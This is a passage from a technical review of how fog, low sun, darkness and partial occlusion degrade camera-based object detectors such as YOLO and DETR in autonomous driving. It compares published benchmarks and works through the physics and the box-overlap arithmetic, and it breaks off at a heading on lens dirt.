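Real fog drifts and thins during recording, and few datasets include visibility measurements. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, therefore made fog in an indoor test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They filled the hall until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recorded for around ten minutes as the fog cleared to 100 metres, measuring visibility throughout. They repeated this at ten target distances from 5 to 50 metres. The targets, all stationary, were a car, a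 pedestrian dummy and a calibration ball.

They then ran two COCO-pretrained detectors, YOLO11x and DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, on some of the images and recorded the confidence score for the dummy. The values of t in the table come from the fog equation.

| Condition | Distance to dummy (m) | t | YOLO11x score | DETR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Fog, visibility about 100 m | 20 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
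| Fog, visibility about 30 m | 10 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility about 10 m | 10 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both detectors found the dummy at 10 metres even when visibility was only about 10 metres. YOLO11x gave it a higher score in that fog than at 50 metres in dry air. Evidently, an object that fills much of the image can still be detected after a severe loss of contrast.

Fog did much more harm at longer distances. Fadl and colleagues report that confidence scores for both YOLO11x and DETR dropped noticeably beyond 30 metres, and that YOLO11x failed to detect the dummy at the longer distances when visibility was low. DETR did better, especially in heavy rain. The researchers think this may be because it applies attention across the whole image. DETR's higher scores alone don't show that it is more robust, because confidence may be scaled differently in the two families.

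The experiment gives little evidence of how often a vehicle would miss a pedestrian. Fadl and colleagues discarded detections with scores below 0.5, and they don't report the share of images in which each detector found the dummy. If the published scores are averages over successful detections only, a detector could miss the dummy in half the images and still score 0.83. The visibility figures are also approximate. The instrument measured the fog in only one part of the hall, and the fog shifted as it met the cold floor and walls, so the researchers had to average the measurements over at least 30 seconds.

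### Four densities of fog on the same streets

Adding synthetic fog to clear images lets researchers test detectors on thousands of objects at an exact fog density. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, did this with the Waymo Open Dataset, driving scenes collected by the robotaxi company Waymo. The fog equation requires the distance to every pixel, which the dataset doesn't provide, so they estimated it with a neural network. They trained a YOLOv12m on 8,100 clear images and tested it on 4,800 others, first clear and then with four densities of fog. They also trained a separate YOLOv12m for each density.

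| β (per metre) | Visibility (m) | Recall, trained on clear images | mAP50, trained on clear images | Recall, trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | no limit | 0.363 | 0.424 | – |
| 0.03 | 100 | 0.276 | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| 0.06 | 50 | 0.196 | 0.255 | 0.302 |
| 0.09 | 33 | 0.123 | 0.188 | 0.275 |
| 0.12 | 25 | 0.076 | 0.141 | 0.232 |

The detector trained on clear images lost almost four-fifths of its recall in the thickest fog. Recall fell fairly steadily, by 7 to 9 percentage points for each increase of 0.03 in β except the last, which lowered it by 5. Nearly a third of the total loss had already occurred at a visibility of 100 metres.

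The curve looks different when plotted against visibility. Recall fell by 0.16 percentage points for each metre of visibility lost between 100 and 50 metres, and by 0.48 points per metre between 50 and 25 metres. In the 2019 rain study, however, which tested six detectors on KITTI images with seven levels of added fog, accuracy on cars and pedestrians fell roughly in a straight line with visibility. The shape of the curve evidently depends on the images and on the range of fog tested.

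Detection of very small targets may fall sooner as fog thickens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) covers drones in flight, which are small and stand out little from their background. The lowest level of synthetic fog caused about a third of the total loss in mAP50-95, and over 90 per cent of the loss had occurred by the sixth level. But the fog in the main test was thickest in the part of the picture where most drones appear, so its levels don't convert clearly to metres of visibility, and the lowest may already have been dense.

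Part of the drop in detection on the Waymo images came from objects that fog had hidden. With β at 0.12, even a black object more than 46 metres away differs from pure white fog by less than one brightness level, so an ordinary 8-bit image holds practically no trace of it. Because Chaar and Weidl count objects out to 100 metres, no detector could find all of them.

Much of the remaining loss occurred because the detector had not been trained on foggy images. In the thickest fog, training on the same fog raised recall from 0.076 to 0.232, recovering more than half of what the detector trained on clear images had lost. The foggy images must therefore have contained enough information to detect the additional objects.

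Detectors trained on thinner fog did better in the thickest fog than the detector trained on it. Those trained with β at 0.06 and 0.09 reached recalls of 0.242 and 0.254. Chaar and Weidl suggest that extreme fog degrades the training images too much for the detector to learn well. The labels may contribute, since a detector trained on very thick fog has to predict boxes for cars that are no longer visible. The detector trained on the thickest fog also did badly on clear images, with a recall of 0.224. Chaar and Weidl propose switching between three detectors, for clear air, light fog and moderate fog.

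The recall figures depend on an unreported confidence threshold. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches at any threshold, yet every mAP50 in the table for the clear-trained detector is higher than the recall beside it. The recall figures must therefore exclude low-scoring boxes that the mAP50 includes. In the thickest fog, a lower threshold would have raised recall from under 8 per cent to at least 14, because the detector still found some of the objects counted as missed but gave them low scores. It would also have let through more false boxes.

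### Do pedestrians suffer more than cars?

In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) found that fog reduced detection of pedestrians more than detection of cars, as might be expected since pedestrians are narrower. They trained a YOLOv3 on clear KITTI images and tested it on versions with synthetic fog. Average precision fell from 87.7 to 45.2 for cars, a loss of 48 per cent, and from 67.3 to 23.1 for pedestrians, a loss of 66 per cent. They don't state the visibility used for these figures, though one of their example images shows fog with a visibility of 20 metres.

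Real fog in the ACDC dataset had a similar but weaker effect. The three YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN lost 9 to 13 per cent of their accuracy on people and less than 1 per cent on cars, while DETR lost about 11 per cent on both.

The pattern did not hold in Mohamed and Huang's tests. In synthetic fog with a visibility of 150 metres, their Faster R-CNN, trained on clear images, lost 23 per cent on vehicles and 22 per cent on pedestrians. YOLOX-S, a YOLO detector, lost 17 per cent on vehicles and 12 per cent on pedestrians. Vehicles in their Waymo images may have been farther away on average than pedestrians, which would offset the advantage of their larger size, but the paper does not break down the results by distance.

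### Why did real fog cost so little on ACDC?

In the published ACDC results, YOLO11m's mAP50 showed almost no loss in fog, but the model detected people less well. It found 55 per cent of people in clear daylight and 45 per cent in fog. Average precision fell by 0.065 for people and 0.005 for cars, but rose by 0.071 for buses and 0.024 for trucks. Because mAP50 gives every class equal weight, the gain on 23 buses more than cancelled the loss on 238 people.

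On ACDC, the loss on cars and people together was about 5 per cent, far below the losses on Waymo. Thin fog could explain this. At a visibility of 300 metres, an object 25 metres away keeps 78 per cent of its contrast, and few detectors would miss it. But ACDC doesn't include visibility measurements, so the thickness of its fog is unknown.

The distance of the objects could matter just as much. Suppose visibility is 100 metres and a detector finds every object that keeps at least a quarter of its contrast. It will find a car at 15 metres, where t is 0.64, and miss one at 60 metres, where t is 0.17. In the same fog, it will miss 10 per cent of the cars in a test if 90 per cent are at 15 metres and the rest at 60, but 50 per cent if the cars are split evenly between the two distances.

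Results from tests with known visibility do differ this widely. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) added fog to KITTI images and ran a COCO-pretrained YOLOv8m on them without further training. Its average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.43 in clear air to 0.41 at a visibility of 75 metres, 0.39 at 50 and 0.37 at 30. At 50 metres, the loss was 9 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of mAP50 in the Waymo study and 61 per cent for vehicles in the simulated scenes of *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026).

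The loss depends on more than visibility. Panwar and colleagues include vehicles up to 100 metres away, so at a visibility of 50 metres many are beyond the visible range. The KITTI pedestrians may have been much closer. YOLOv8m's clear-air score of 0.43 also suggests that it was already missing many of the harder pedestrians, so those could not add to its loss in fog. Both explanations are conjecture, because Venkatachalam and colleagues don't report results by distance either.

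Labelling may affect the measured loss more than any of these factors. When researchers add fog to a clear image, they can keep the boxes drawn on the clear version, as Mohamed and Huang did, so a car completely hidden by the fog still counts as a missed object. In a photograph of real fog, such a car may have no box. ACDC's clear photographs of the same places come from other drives, so they don't show the cars and pedestrians that the fog hid. If many road users went unlabelled, the measured loss would be too small, however thick the fog was, but their number can't be determined from the ACDC results.

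Reporting recall by both distance and visibility would distinguish between most of these explanations. Lidar or radar could supply the distances, and radar could also detect some vehicles that annotators cannot see.

### What synthetic fog leaves out

Most of the steep losses come from tests with synthetic fog, so it matters how closely that fog resembles real fog. The equation usually assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere, but real fog forms banks and patches. Even in the closed hall in Ingolstadt, visibility kept fluctuating. Visibility from a vehicle may therefore drop from good to almost nothing within a second, and tests with uniform fog do not reproduce such drops.

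Errors in estimated distance have a large effect because distance is in the exponent. If the depth network places a car at 19 metres when it is 25 metres away, fog with a β of 0.12 leaves the car with about 10 per cent of its contrast instead of 5. Such errors are common. Mohamed and Huang compared the depth network they used with lidar on KITTI and found that only 81 per cent of its estimates were within 25 per cent of the true distance. The network Chaar and Weidl used was trained on Cityscapes, which shows European streets through a different camera, and they report no check of its distances on Waymo.

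Another simplification is to treat the airlight as pure white, which Chaar and Weidl mention as a common choice. Mohamed and Huang found that the airlight averaged about 64 per cent of full brightness in one collection of real foggy images and about 85 per cent in another.

Adding fog to a finished photograph also makes its noise unrealistically low. The equation multiplies the whole image by t, including the camera noise, so the noise fades along with the car. In a real foggy photograph the noise does not fade, which makes the faint car harder to pick out.

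Other effects are usually left out. Fog can leave droplets on the lens or windscreen, which blur part of the image. At night, a vehicle's own headlights light up the fog, so the airlight is brightest close to the car, whereas the equation uses a constant, A. Fadl and colleagues leave headlight effects to future work, even though they use real fog. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes tests with high beams on in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. The chamber can produce fog with small or large droplets, for which the equation gives the same result if the visibility is the same. But the chamber is only 30 metres long, too short to test the distances at which a fast vehicle must start braking.

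Synthetic fog makes detection too easy because it lacks noise, lens droplets and headlight scatter, but it is also a harsher test than labelled photographs of real fog because it keeps labels for objects that have completely vanished. The losses on Waymo could therefore be larger or smaller than they would be in real fog of the same visibility.

More realistic synthetic fog does not necessarily produce better detectors. Volunteers judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older method's in 93 per cent of comparisons, but detectors pretrained on it did no better on real fog than those pretrained on the older method's fog. When training included no real foggy images, their detectors trained on synthetic fog scored slightly lower on real fog (an mAP of 0.059 to 0.063) than the one trained on clear images (0.065). All three scores are so low that differences in country and camera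 may have hidden any effect of the synthetic fog.

Studies also use the same name for different fog densities. "Moderate" fog means a visibility of 50 metres in Chaar and Weidl's study, 100 in Panwar and colleagues', 150 in Mohamed and Huang's and 375 in the 2019 rain study. Readers can still convert between these scales because each gives the visibility in metres. Chaar and Weidl's earlier work in the driving simulator CARLA graded fog only as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and neither these percentages nor Pettersen and Zhu's have a stated equivalent in metres.

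## What do low sun and darkness do to detection?

A low sun scatters stray light inside the camera, much as fog scatters it into the path between an object and the camera. After sunset, the problem is too little light. Low sun and darkness have different causes and need different tests, though writers often group them under "low sun" or "poor lighting".

Low-sun glare occurs when the sun is just above the horizon and roughly ahead. Pixels around the sun saturate, meaning they reach their highest value and record no further detail. Some sunlight scatters in the lens and spreads a pale veil over the image, or forms the bright spots and streaks known as flare. A pedestrian between the camera and the sun appears as a dark silhouette.

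Low light sets in as the sun nears the horizon and lasts through the night. Few photons reach the sensor, so the image is noisy. Longer exposures collect more light but blur anything that moves, and oncoming headlights cause glare in the image. Simulations that vary the sun's angle, such as NIST's, therefore test different conditions when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon than when it is 10 degrees below.

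Even the term "glare" is ambiguous. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, lists a glare check for pedestrians at night, when the glare can only come from lamps, in *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2025). The 2026 document of the same name uses the heading "Illumination – Glare", which doesn't specify the light source.

### Why one exposure is not enough

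A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest light a pixel can record before it saturates and the faintest light that stands out from the noise. Light releases electrons in each pixel, and the camera counts them. If a pixel holds up to 10,000 electrons and its electronics add noise of about 5 electrons, its dynamic range is 10,000 / 5, or 2,000 to 1. Engineers usually express this in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀(2,000), or 66 dB.

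Suppose this camera faces a low sun, and a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a shaded wall. The table gives plausible brightnesses in candelas per square metre (cd/m²).

| Part of the scene | Brightness (cd/m²) | Electrons, short exposure | Electrons, exposure 50 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky beside the sun | 100,000 | 10,000 | saturated |
| Road reflecting the sun | 5,000 | 500 | saturated |
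| Shaded wall | 64 | 6 | 320 |
| Dark coat | 16 | 2 | 80 |

The short exposure is just short enough to avoid saturating the sky, but the coat and the wall differ by only about 5 electrons, no more than the noise. The longer exposure increases the difference to 240 electrons, but it saturates everything brighter than 2,000 cd/m², so a car on the bright stretch of road could lose its outline. The sun's disc, which can be thousands of times brighter than the sky around it, saturates in both exposures.

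Driving cameras usually combine exposures of different lengths. Manufacturers commonly quote a dynamic range of 120 dB, or a million to one, which easily covers everything in the table. But a moving object shifts between exposures, which can leave false edges. Software must also compress the result into the range the detector expects, often 256 levels, which can shrink small differences again.

Combining exposures doesn't remove the veil, because the stray light reaches the sensor mixed with light from the scene. If it adds 200 cd/m² everywhere, the coat rises to 216 and the wall to 264, so the wall goes from four times as bright as the coat to only 1.2 times. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) shows this loss of contrast and a shift in colour across whole images, though with two unusual lens designs rather than an ordinary car camera.

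Ma, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving*, attribute flare to light scattered by dust and scratches and light reflected by the glass surfaces inside the lens. Cars in long service collect dust and scratches, so a test with a clean new camera may understate flare.

### When is the sun in the picture?

The car camera that Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested has a field of view 52 degrees wide and 42 degrees high. If it points level, the image extends 21 degrees above the horizon. The sun's height in the image, as a share of the way from the horizon to the top edge, is

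tan(sun's elevation) / tan(21°)

This gives 0.23 for a sun at 5 degrees and 0.46 at 10 degrees, so the sun is well inside the picture at both elevations. Tilting the camera down by 5 degrees lowers the highest visible sun elevation to 16 degrees. For the sun to be in the picture, the vehicle must also be heading within about 26 degrees of the sun's direction.

At 50 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Frankfurt and Prague, the sun at the equinox takes about an hour after sunrise to reach 10 degrees above the horizon and two and a quarter hours to reach 21 degrees. In midwinter it never gets above 17 degrees, so it can be in the camera image at noon when the car is heading south. When the sun is slightly above the top edge of the image, its light still strikes the lens and windscreen and can cause a veil of glare.

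A low sun should be directly behind signs and traffic lights more often than behind pedestrians. On a level road, a sign 2 metres higher than the camera and 25 metres ahead is 4.6 degrees above the horizon, almost in line with a sun at 5 degrees. An adult's head at the same distance is less than 1 degree above the horizon. Veiling glare and the choice of exposure still affect all of these objects.

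### Traffic signs in real glare

Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) collected 2,157 images of US traffic signs in sun glare for *GLARE*, taken from 33 dashcam videos recorded around Orlando, Florida. They trained seven detectors on these images, on LISA (an older US sign dataset without strong glare), and on both together. They then tested the detectors on GLARE images held back from training. The scores below are mAP50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

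| Detector | Trained on LISA | Trained on GLARE | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 26.9 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| YOLOX | 17.0 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 24.8 | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| TOOD | 57.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Deformable DETR | 42.1 | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 35.3 | 55.1 | 68.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (Swin Transformer) | 39.3 | 68.7 | 73.9 |
| Average | 34.7 | 59.2 | 67.9 |

Gray and colleagues conclude that sun glare noticeably impairs sign detection, but the gap between the first two columns doesn't measure that effect, because they had no glare-free images of the same scenes. LISA comes from other cameras and other roads, and some of its images are greyscale. Training on GLARE exposed the detectors to glare, but also to the cameras and signs in the test. About half of the sign types appear in only one video, so for some of them the training and test images may show the same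 sign moments apart. The LISA-trained detectors were also tested on a smaller set of images, limited to sign types that occur in both datasets.

TOOD, a single-pass detector outside the YOLO family, gained only 6 points from training on GLARE instead of LISA, while YOLOv8 gained 34. Many of the signs that the YOLO versions missed must have remained detectable despite the glare, because TOOD found them after training on LISA alone. TOOD's training used images at several scales, which may have prepared it better for signs of unfamiliar size.

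This fits the finding in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, that the glare in GLARE is mostly in the sky, not on the signs. The survey also notes that each GLARE image has a label for only one sign. A correct detection of a second sign may therefore count as a false positive.

Deformable DETR beat all three YOLO versions in every column, but it started from COCO-pretrained weights and they started from random ones. When Gray and colleagues started YOLOv8 from COCO-pretrained weights too, it scored 61.7 after training on GLARE, level with Deformable DETR. After training on LISA, it scored 22.3, slightly worse than it did from random weights, so pretraining doesn't explain Deformable DETR's lead there.

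For *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions*, Wang, Yao and Shi drove a test car in 2024 and selected 800 images with moderate to severe exposure problems or blur. They trained small YOLO models on 640 of the images and tested them on the other 160. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, YOLO11n found 68 per cent of the cars and 31 per cent of the trucks, while YOLOv10n found 53 and 19 per cent. Accepting lower-scoring boxes raised YOLOv10n's recall for cars to 77 per cent but reduced its precision from 94 to 74 per cent. The model had evidently produced boxes for many of the missed cars, but with scores below the threshold.

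These results don't show how much of the loss strong light caused, because Wang and colleagues report no separate scores for exposure and blur, and none for ordinary images from the same car. Their truck class also ranges from pickups to container lorries, which could make trucks hard to detect in any light.

### Does painted-on flare resemble the real thing?

Adding flare to a clear image isolates the effect of flare, because everything else stays the same. In an early test of this kind, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Object Detectors in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2024), Patel, Agrawal and Nguyen added sun flare and other effects to 9,700 road images and ran eight YOLO models on them. With flare, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. But the reference boxes came from another model, YOLOv5s, running on the clean images, so a detector scored well by agreeing with YOLOv5s, even where YOLOv5s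 was wrong. The two top scores belong to YOLOv5n and YOLOv5x, which are from the same family. Those two also have identical scores in all three conditions with flare or shadow, which looks like a copying error.

Ma and colleagues overlaid flares on BDD100K's 10,000 validation images, which have human labels, and made six versions of each. Daytime images got one flare and night images got up to six. A YOLOv5m trained without added flare reached an average precision of 0.643 for cars, 0.535 for traffic signs, 0.440 for pedestrians and 0.302 for riders. These scores are all for images with flare, so they don't measure how much flare lowered precision.

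In their examples, moving a flare around the same scene changed the confidence scores, so its position matters as well as its strength. Measures of pixel change poorly predicted how far a detector's confidence dropped. *FlareX* (2025) includes examples in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them after software removed the flare. In another example, flare caused it to mislabel bicycles as motorcycles. These are selected pictures, without scores.

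A camera shortens its exposure when a low sun enters the picture, which makes shaded objects darker and noisier. Painting flare onto an existing image leaves the exposure unchanged and doesn't turn the objects ahead into silhouettes. Ma and colleagues also placed their flares at random, so some may appear on the road surface.

In *Reliable Perception under Veiling Glare*, Raihana, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic veiling glare with natural glare from the same dataset. The two agreed well for mild to moderate glare, but this result doesn't cover severe glare, where detectors should struggle most. The comparison also relied on image measures, including some that Ma and colleagues found to be poor guides to detection. Two images can match on such measures even when a detector misses a pedestrian in only one of them.

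### Few datasets label glare

*Let the sunshine in* (2020) found no public dataset for training its sun-glare detector and introduced a new one. Six years later, Raihana and colleagues still describe real glare datasets as limited in number and diversity, and Ma and colleagues report that few large driving datasets pair images with and without flare.

BDD100K labels weather and time of day but not glare, and ACDC's four conditions do not include glare. GLARE is the only dataset discussed here that consists of sun-glare images with labelled road objects, all of which are signs. Gray and colleagues described four types of glare but did not sort the images by type.

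A detector's score on clear daytime images covers an unknown number taken against the sun, and nobody can separate these without inspecting the images. The published tests don't establish how many pedestrians a detector misses in sun glare, at what sun angle the losses begin, or whether YOLO performs better in glare than DETR or RT-DETR. A camera in a parked car could provide some of the missing pairs of images with and without glare by recording the same street as the sun moves behind a building and out again.

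### What darkness takes away

Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N electrons on average, its count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The table applies this to a white surface and includes the 5 electrons of electronic noise from the earlier example, so the total noise is √(N + 5²).

| Light on the surface | Exposure (milliseconds) | Electrons | Noise | Signal divided by noise |
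|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast day, 10,000 lux | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Street lamps, 10 lux | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Street lamps, 10 lux | 20 | 200 | 15 | 13 |
| Near darkness, 1 lux | 20 | 20 | 7 | 3 |

A dark coat might reflect a tenth as much light as the white surface. At 1 lux it would yield 2 electrons, well below the noise. Amplifying the signal brightens the image but also amplifies the noise.

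The longer exposure blurs the image. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, its camera rotates by 0.4 degrees during a 20-millisecond exposure. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, that smears everything by about 4 pixels, while a pedestrian half a metre wide and 25 metres away is only 11 pixels wide.

Headlights help most at short range because their light spreads out with distance. A pedestrian at 50 metres receives a quarter of the light that reaches one at 25 metres and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects a sixteenth as much light. By day it would collect a quarter as much, because daylight is equally bright at both distances. Reflective signs are less affected because they send much of the light back towards the car, and lit lamps are visible without headlights.

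Lamps cause other errors, however. Ma and colleagues point out that a detector may mistake night-time flare for a vehicle because flare, like headlights, appears as pairs of bright spots. *PaniCar* (2025) describes tests in which four detectors' confidence scores for a car became unstable when emergency lights flashed in the dark. The scores stayed high in good light or with the flashing lights off. BDD100K, the source of many night images in this research, has none with emergency lights on.

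### The same test track by day and by night

Perez and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of day and night. They mounted a camera and a long-range radar on a car and drove it towards car-shaped targets on the same proving ground, in standard conditions and at night. They measured the true distances using satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres, then calculated how often each sensor detected the target in each 10-metre band up to 150 metres.

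The camera's detection rate was much lower at night, and its estimates of the target's distance and speed were worse. Darkness hardly affected the radar, which emits its own signal. The researchers report the detection rates only in graphs. They used no pedestrian targets in these tests, and the camera ran its maker's own software, so the results don't apply directly to YOLO or DETR. But software sold for cars was presumably trained on many night images, so the large drop in its detection rate suggests that a lack of such images is not the whole problem.

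*Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws a milder conclusion, that poor light "slightly affected" the two detectors it compares. It bases this on example scenes, which can't be used to measure how often a detector misses objects.

The best available figures for losses by class come from ACDC, where YOLO11m lost more of its accuracy on people than on cars at night. A larger loss on people is plausible because pedestrians have no lamps and often wear dark clothes. The change of country and camera affects both losses, and Mahin and colleagues don't break them down by distance.

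### Why does night cost more than light fog?

On ACDC, the five detectors lost 50 to 63 per cent of their mAP50 at night and at most 3 per cent in fog. The rare buses and trucks exaggerate this difference, but YOLO11m also missed more people at night than in fog.

Darkness can harm detection more than light fog does, partly because light fog leaves nearby objects most of their contrast and plenty of light still reaches the camera. At night, even a nearby pedestrian may be lost in image noise if the headlight beam misses them. Thick fog can be worse than night, judging by the losses on the Waymo images at a visibility of 25 metres.

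Night also changes what objects look like. A car in light fog looks paler but keeps its outline and windows. At night it may appear as two red lamps and a faint reflection, which a detector trained only on daytime images has not learned to label "car". Darkening a daytime photograph does not reproduce this change or the noise. As with synthetic fog, the software dims the noise along with the scene, which helps explain why darkening did so little harm in Pettersen and Zhu's simulations.

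Training on night images can teach a detector to recognise the red lamps, which may be one reason Bernotas's detectors lost so little accuracy at night. But training cannot help a detector find a coat if the sensor recorded no measurable signal from it.

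## What happens when an object is partly hidden?

Occlusion removes part of an object completely and leaves the rest sharp, whereas fog weakens the contrast of the whole object. In fog with a transmission of 0.5, a pedestrian's legs keep half their contrast, and a detector trained on foggy images can still use them. If a parked car hides the legs, the camera does not record them, and no image processing can recover them. The car's edges and colours also appear inside the pedestrian's bounding box, where they can mislead the detector.

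The effect depends on what is in the way. Road users often hide others of the same class, as when one pedestrian stands in front of another, and the detector has to separate two sets of similar features. Trees and poles look different from road users, but a pole in front of a car can split the visible part of the car in two. Dirt and water on the lens move with the camera, so they cover the same part of every image. They are too close to be in focus, so they appear as soft-edged smears.

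### Grades of occlusion

KITTI's annotators gave each object one of four occlusion levels: fully visible (0), partly occluded (1), largely occluded (2) or unknown (3). CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians in European streets, instead measures how much of each person is visible. Its annotators drew one box around the whole body and another around the visible part, and the visible fraction is the second area divided by the first. If a pedestrian's full box is 40 by 100 pixels and a car hides all but the top 45 pixels, the visible fraction is 0.45. Researchers commonly call pedestrians with a visible fraction between 0.2 and 0.65 heavily occluded. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven pedestrian detectors on finer grades of occlusion, in steps of 10 per cent.

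KITTI's pedestrian boxes also cover the whole body, so a detector has to predict where the hidden feet are. If it draws a perfect box around only the visible 45 per cent, the IoU with the full box is 0.45, and the pedestrian counts as missed at the usual threshold of 0.50. COCO's boxes cover only the visible part of an object, so detectors pretrained on COCO are at a disadvantage on datasets with full-body boxes unless they are trained further.

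### How far does recall fall?

In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x on KITTI and tested it on 709 other pedestrians from the same dataset. It missed 3 per cent of the fully visible pedestrians and 27 per cent of the largely occluded ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, at an average of 16.9 metres compared with 13.2, so they appeared about a fifth smaller in the image. Distance may explain some of the additional misses, but probably not a ninefold increase.

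When YOLOv8x detected a largely occluded pedestrian, its box usually covered the hidden part accurately. The median box height was within 1 per cent of the labelled height at every level of occlusion. But 15 per cent of the boxes for largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10 per cent too short, compared with 1 per cent for visible pedestrians. These figures include only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.50, so a box that stopped at the waist would generally count as a miss.

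The true loss could be larger, because KITTI's labels are incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checked 600 images and found that the original labels left out 41.5 per cent of the objects. If annotators mainly overlooked people who were hard to see, the labelled pedestrians are easier to detect than the ones left out.

There is less evidence on how DETR and RT-DETR perform at each level of occlusion. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal of pedestrians with and without mobility aids, compares seven detectors at several levels. DINO, a descendant of DETR, had the highest mAP when the person was fully visible but did poorly under partial and full occlusion. Deformable DETR, also a descendant, was among the best across the levels, along with YOLOX and Faster R-CNN. Over the whole test, RT-DETR was close to these three and the original DETR was far behind.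 Because the two DETR descendants performed so differently under occlusion, the use of queries alone is a poor guide to how well a detector handles it.

Tests on crowds give overall recall without breaking it down by grade of occlusion. The compact detector in *DensePed-Lite* (2026) found 71 per cent of the people in CrowdHuman, whose images contain 23 people on average, and 53 per cent of those in CityPersons. Some of the missed people may have been small or distant rather than hidden.

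### Hidden legs and hidden faces

Two pedestrians can be hidden to the same degree but have very different body parts in view. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The dataset records whether each of 17 points on the body, such as the ankles, elbows and nose, is visible. For each point, the researchers compared how often each detector missed pedestrians when that point was hidden and when it was visible.

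Hidden points on the lower body raised the miss rate most. Cascade R-CNN, a multi-stage relative of Faster R-CNN, missed 5.6 per cent of all pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Its miss rate was 6.4 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden and 2.5 points higher when the nose was hidden. For the pedestrian detector ALFNet, which missed 34 per cent overall, the differences were 28.7 points for the ankle and 4.4 points for the nose.

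This doesn't prove that detectors rely on ankles. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also count a point as hidden when the person's own body covers it, so anyone facing away has a hidden nose even if the rest of the body is in full view. A hidden ankle more often means something is in front of the person, probably hiding much of the leg too. The result still matters for driving because parked cars hide people from the feet up.

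An object's class can also depend on a small part of it. People with canes were the hardest group to detect in *PMMA*, which suggests that detectors confused them with pedestrians without mobility aids because canes are so thin. Hiding the cane would leave almost the entire person visible but remove the only evidence for the correct label.

### When one pedestrian's box deletes another's

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can delete a correct detection of a partly hidden person. Suppose two people are crossing the road together and, from the car, one is mostly behind the other. Each has a correct box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one box is 10 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.60. NMS with a threshold of 0.50 therefore deletes the lower-scoring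 box as a duplicate.

For two boxes of equal size, with width w and a sideways shift s, the general formula is

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

The table applies it to boxes 40 pixels wide. The visible share is s / w, as if each person filled their box.

| Shift (pixels) | Visible share of the person behind | IoU | Lower-scoring box at threshold 0.50 | Lower-scoring box at threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
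| 5 | 0.13 | 0.78 | deleted | deleted |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | deleted | kept |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.45 | kept | kept |

At an IoU threshold of 0.50, NMS deletes one of the two people's boxes whenever less than a third of the person behind is visible. Raising the threshold to 0.70 keeps more correct boxes but also more duplicates, such as two boxes on a single pedestrian with an IoU of 0.60.

A difference in size reduces the problem. If a child's box of 25 by 60 pixels lies entirely inside an adult's box of 40 by 100, their IoU is only 0.375, so both remain. The detector also keeps a pedestrian in front of a car, because the two boxes belong to different classes. If two people walk together, the vehicle will probably brake for the one it has detected. The error matters more when they separate, because the tracking software then has no record of how the second person was moving.

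DETR, RT-DETR and the one-to-one heads of YOLOv10 and YOLO26 don't use NMS, so they can return separate boxes for two pedestrians however close together they are. But when only a narrow strip of the second person is visible, the network may treat that strip as part of the first person and return only one box. It still has to estimate how far the hidden body extends, and it may give a correct box too low a score.

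Results on crowded scenes show no clear benefit from leaving out non-maximum suppression (NMS). In the CrowdHuman comparison in *DensePed-Lite*, RT-DETR, which does not use NMS, reached an AP50 of 80.8 per cent. Mamba-YOLO-T, a YOLO variant with less than a third as many parameters, reached 81.8 per cent.

### Mud on the lens

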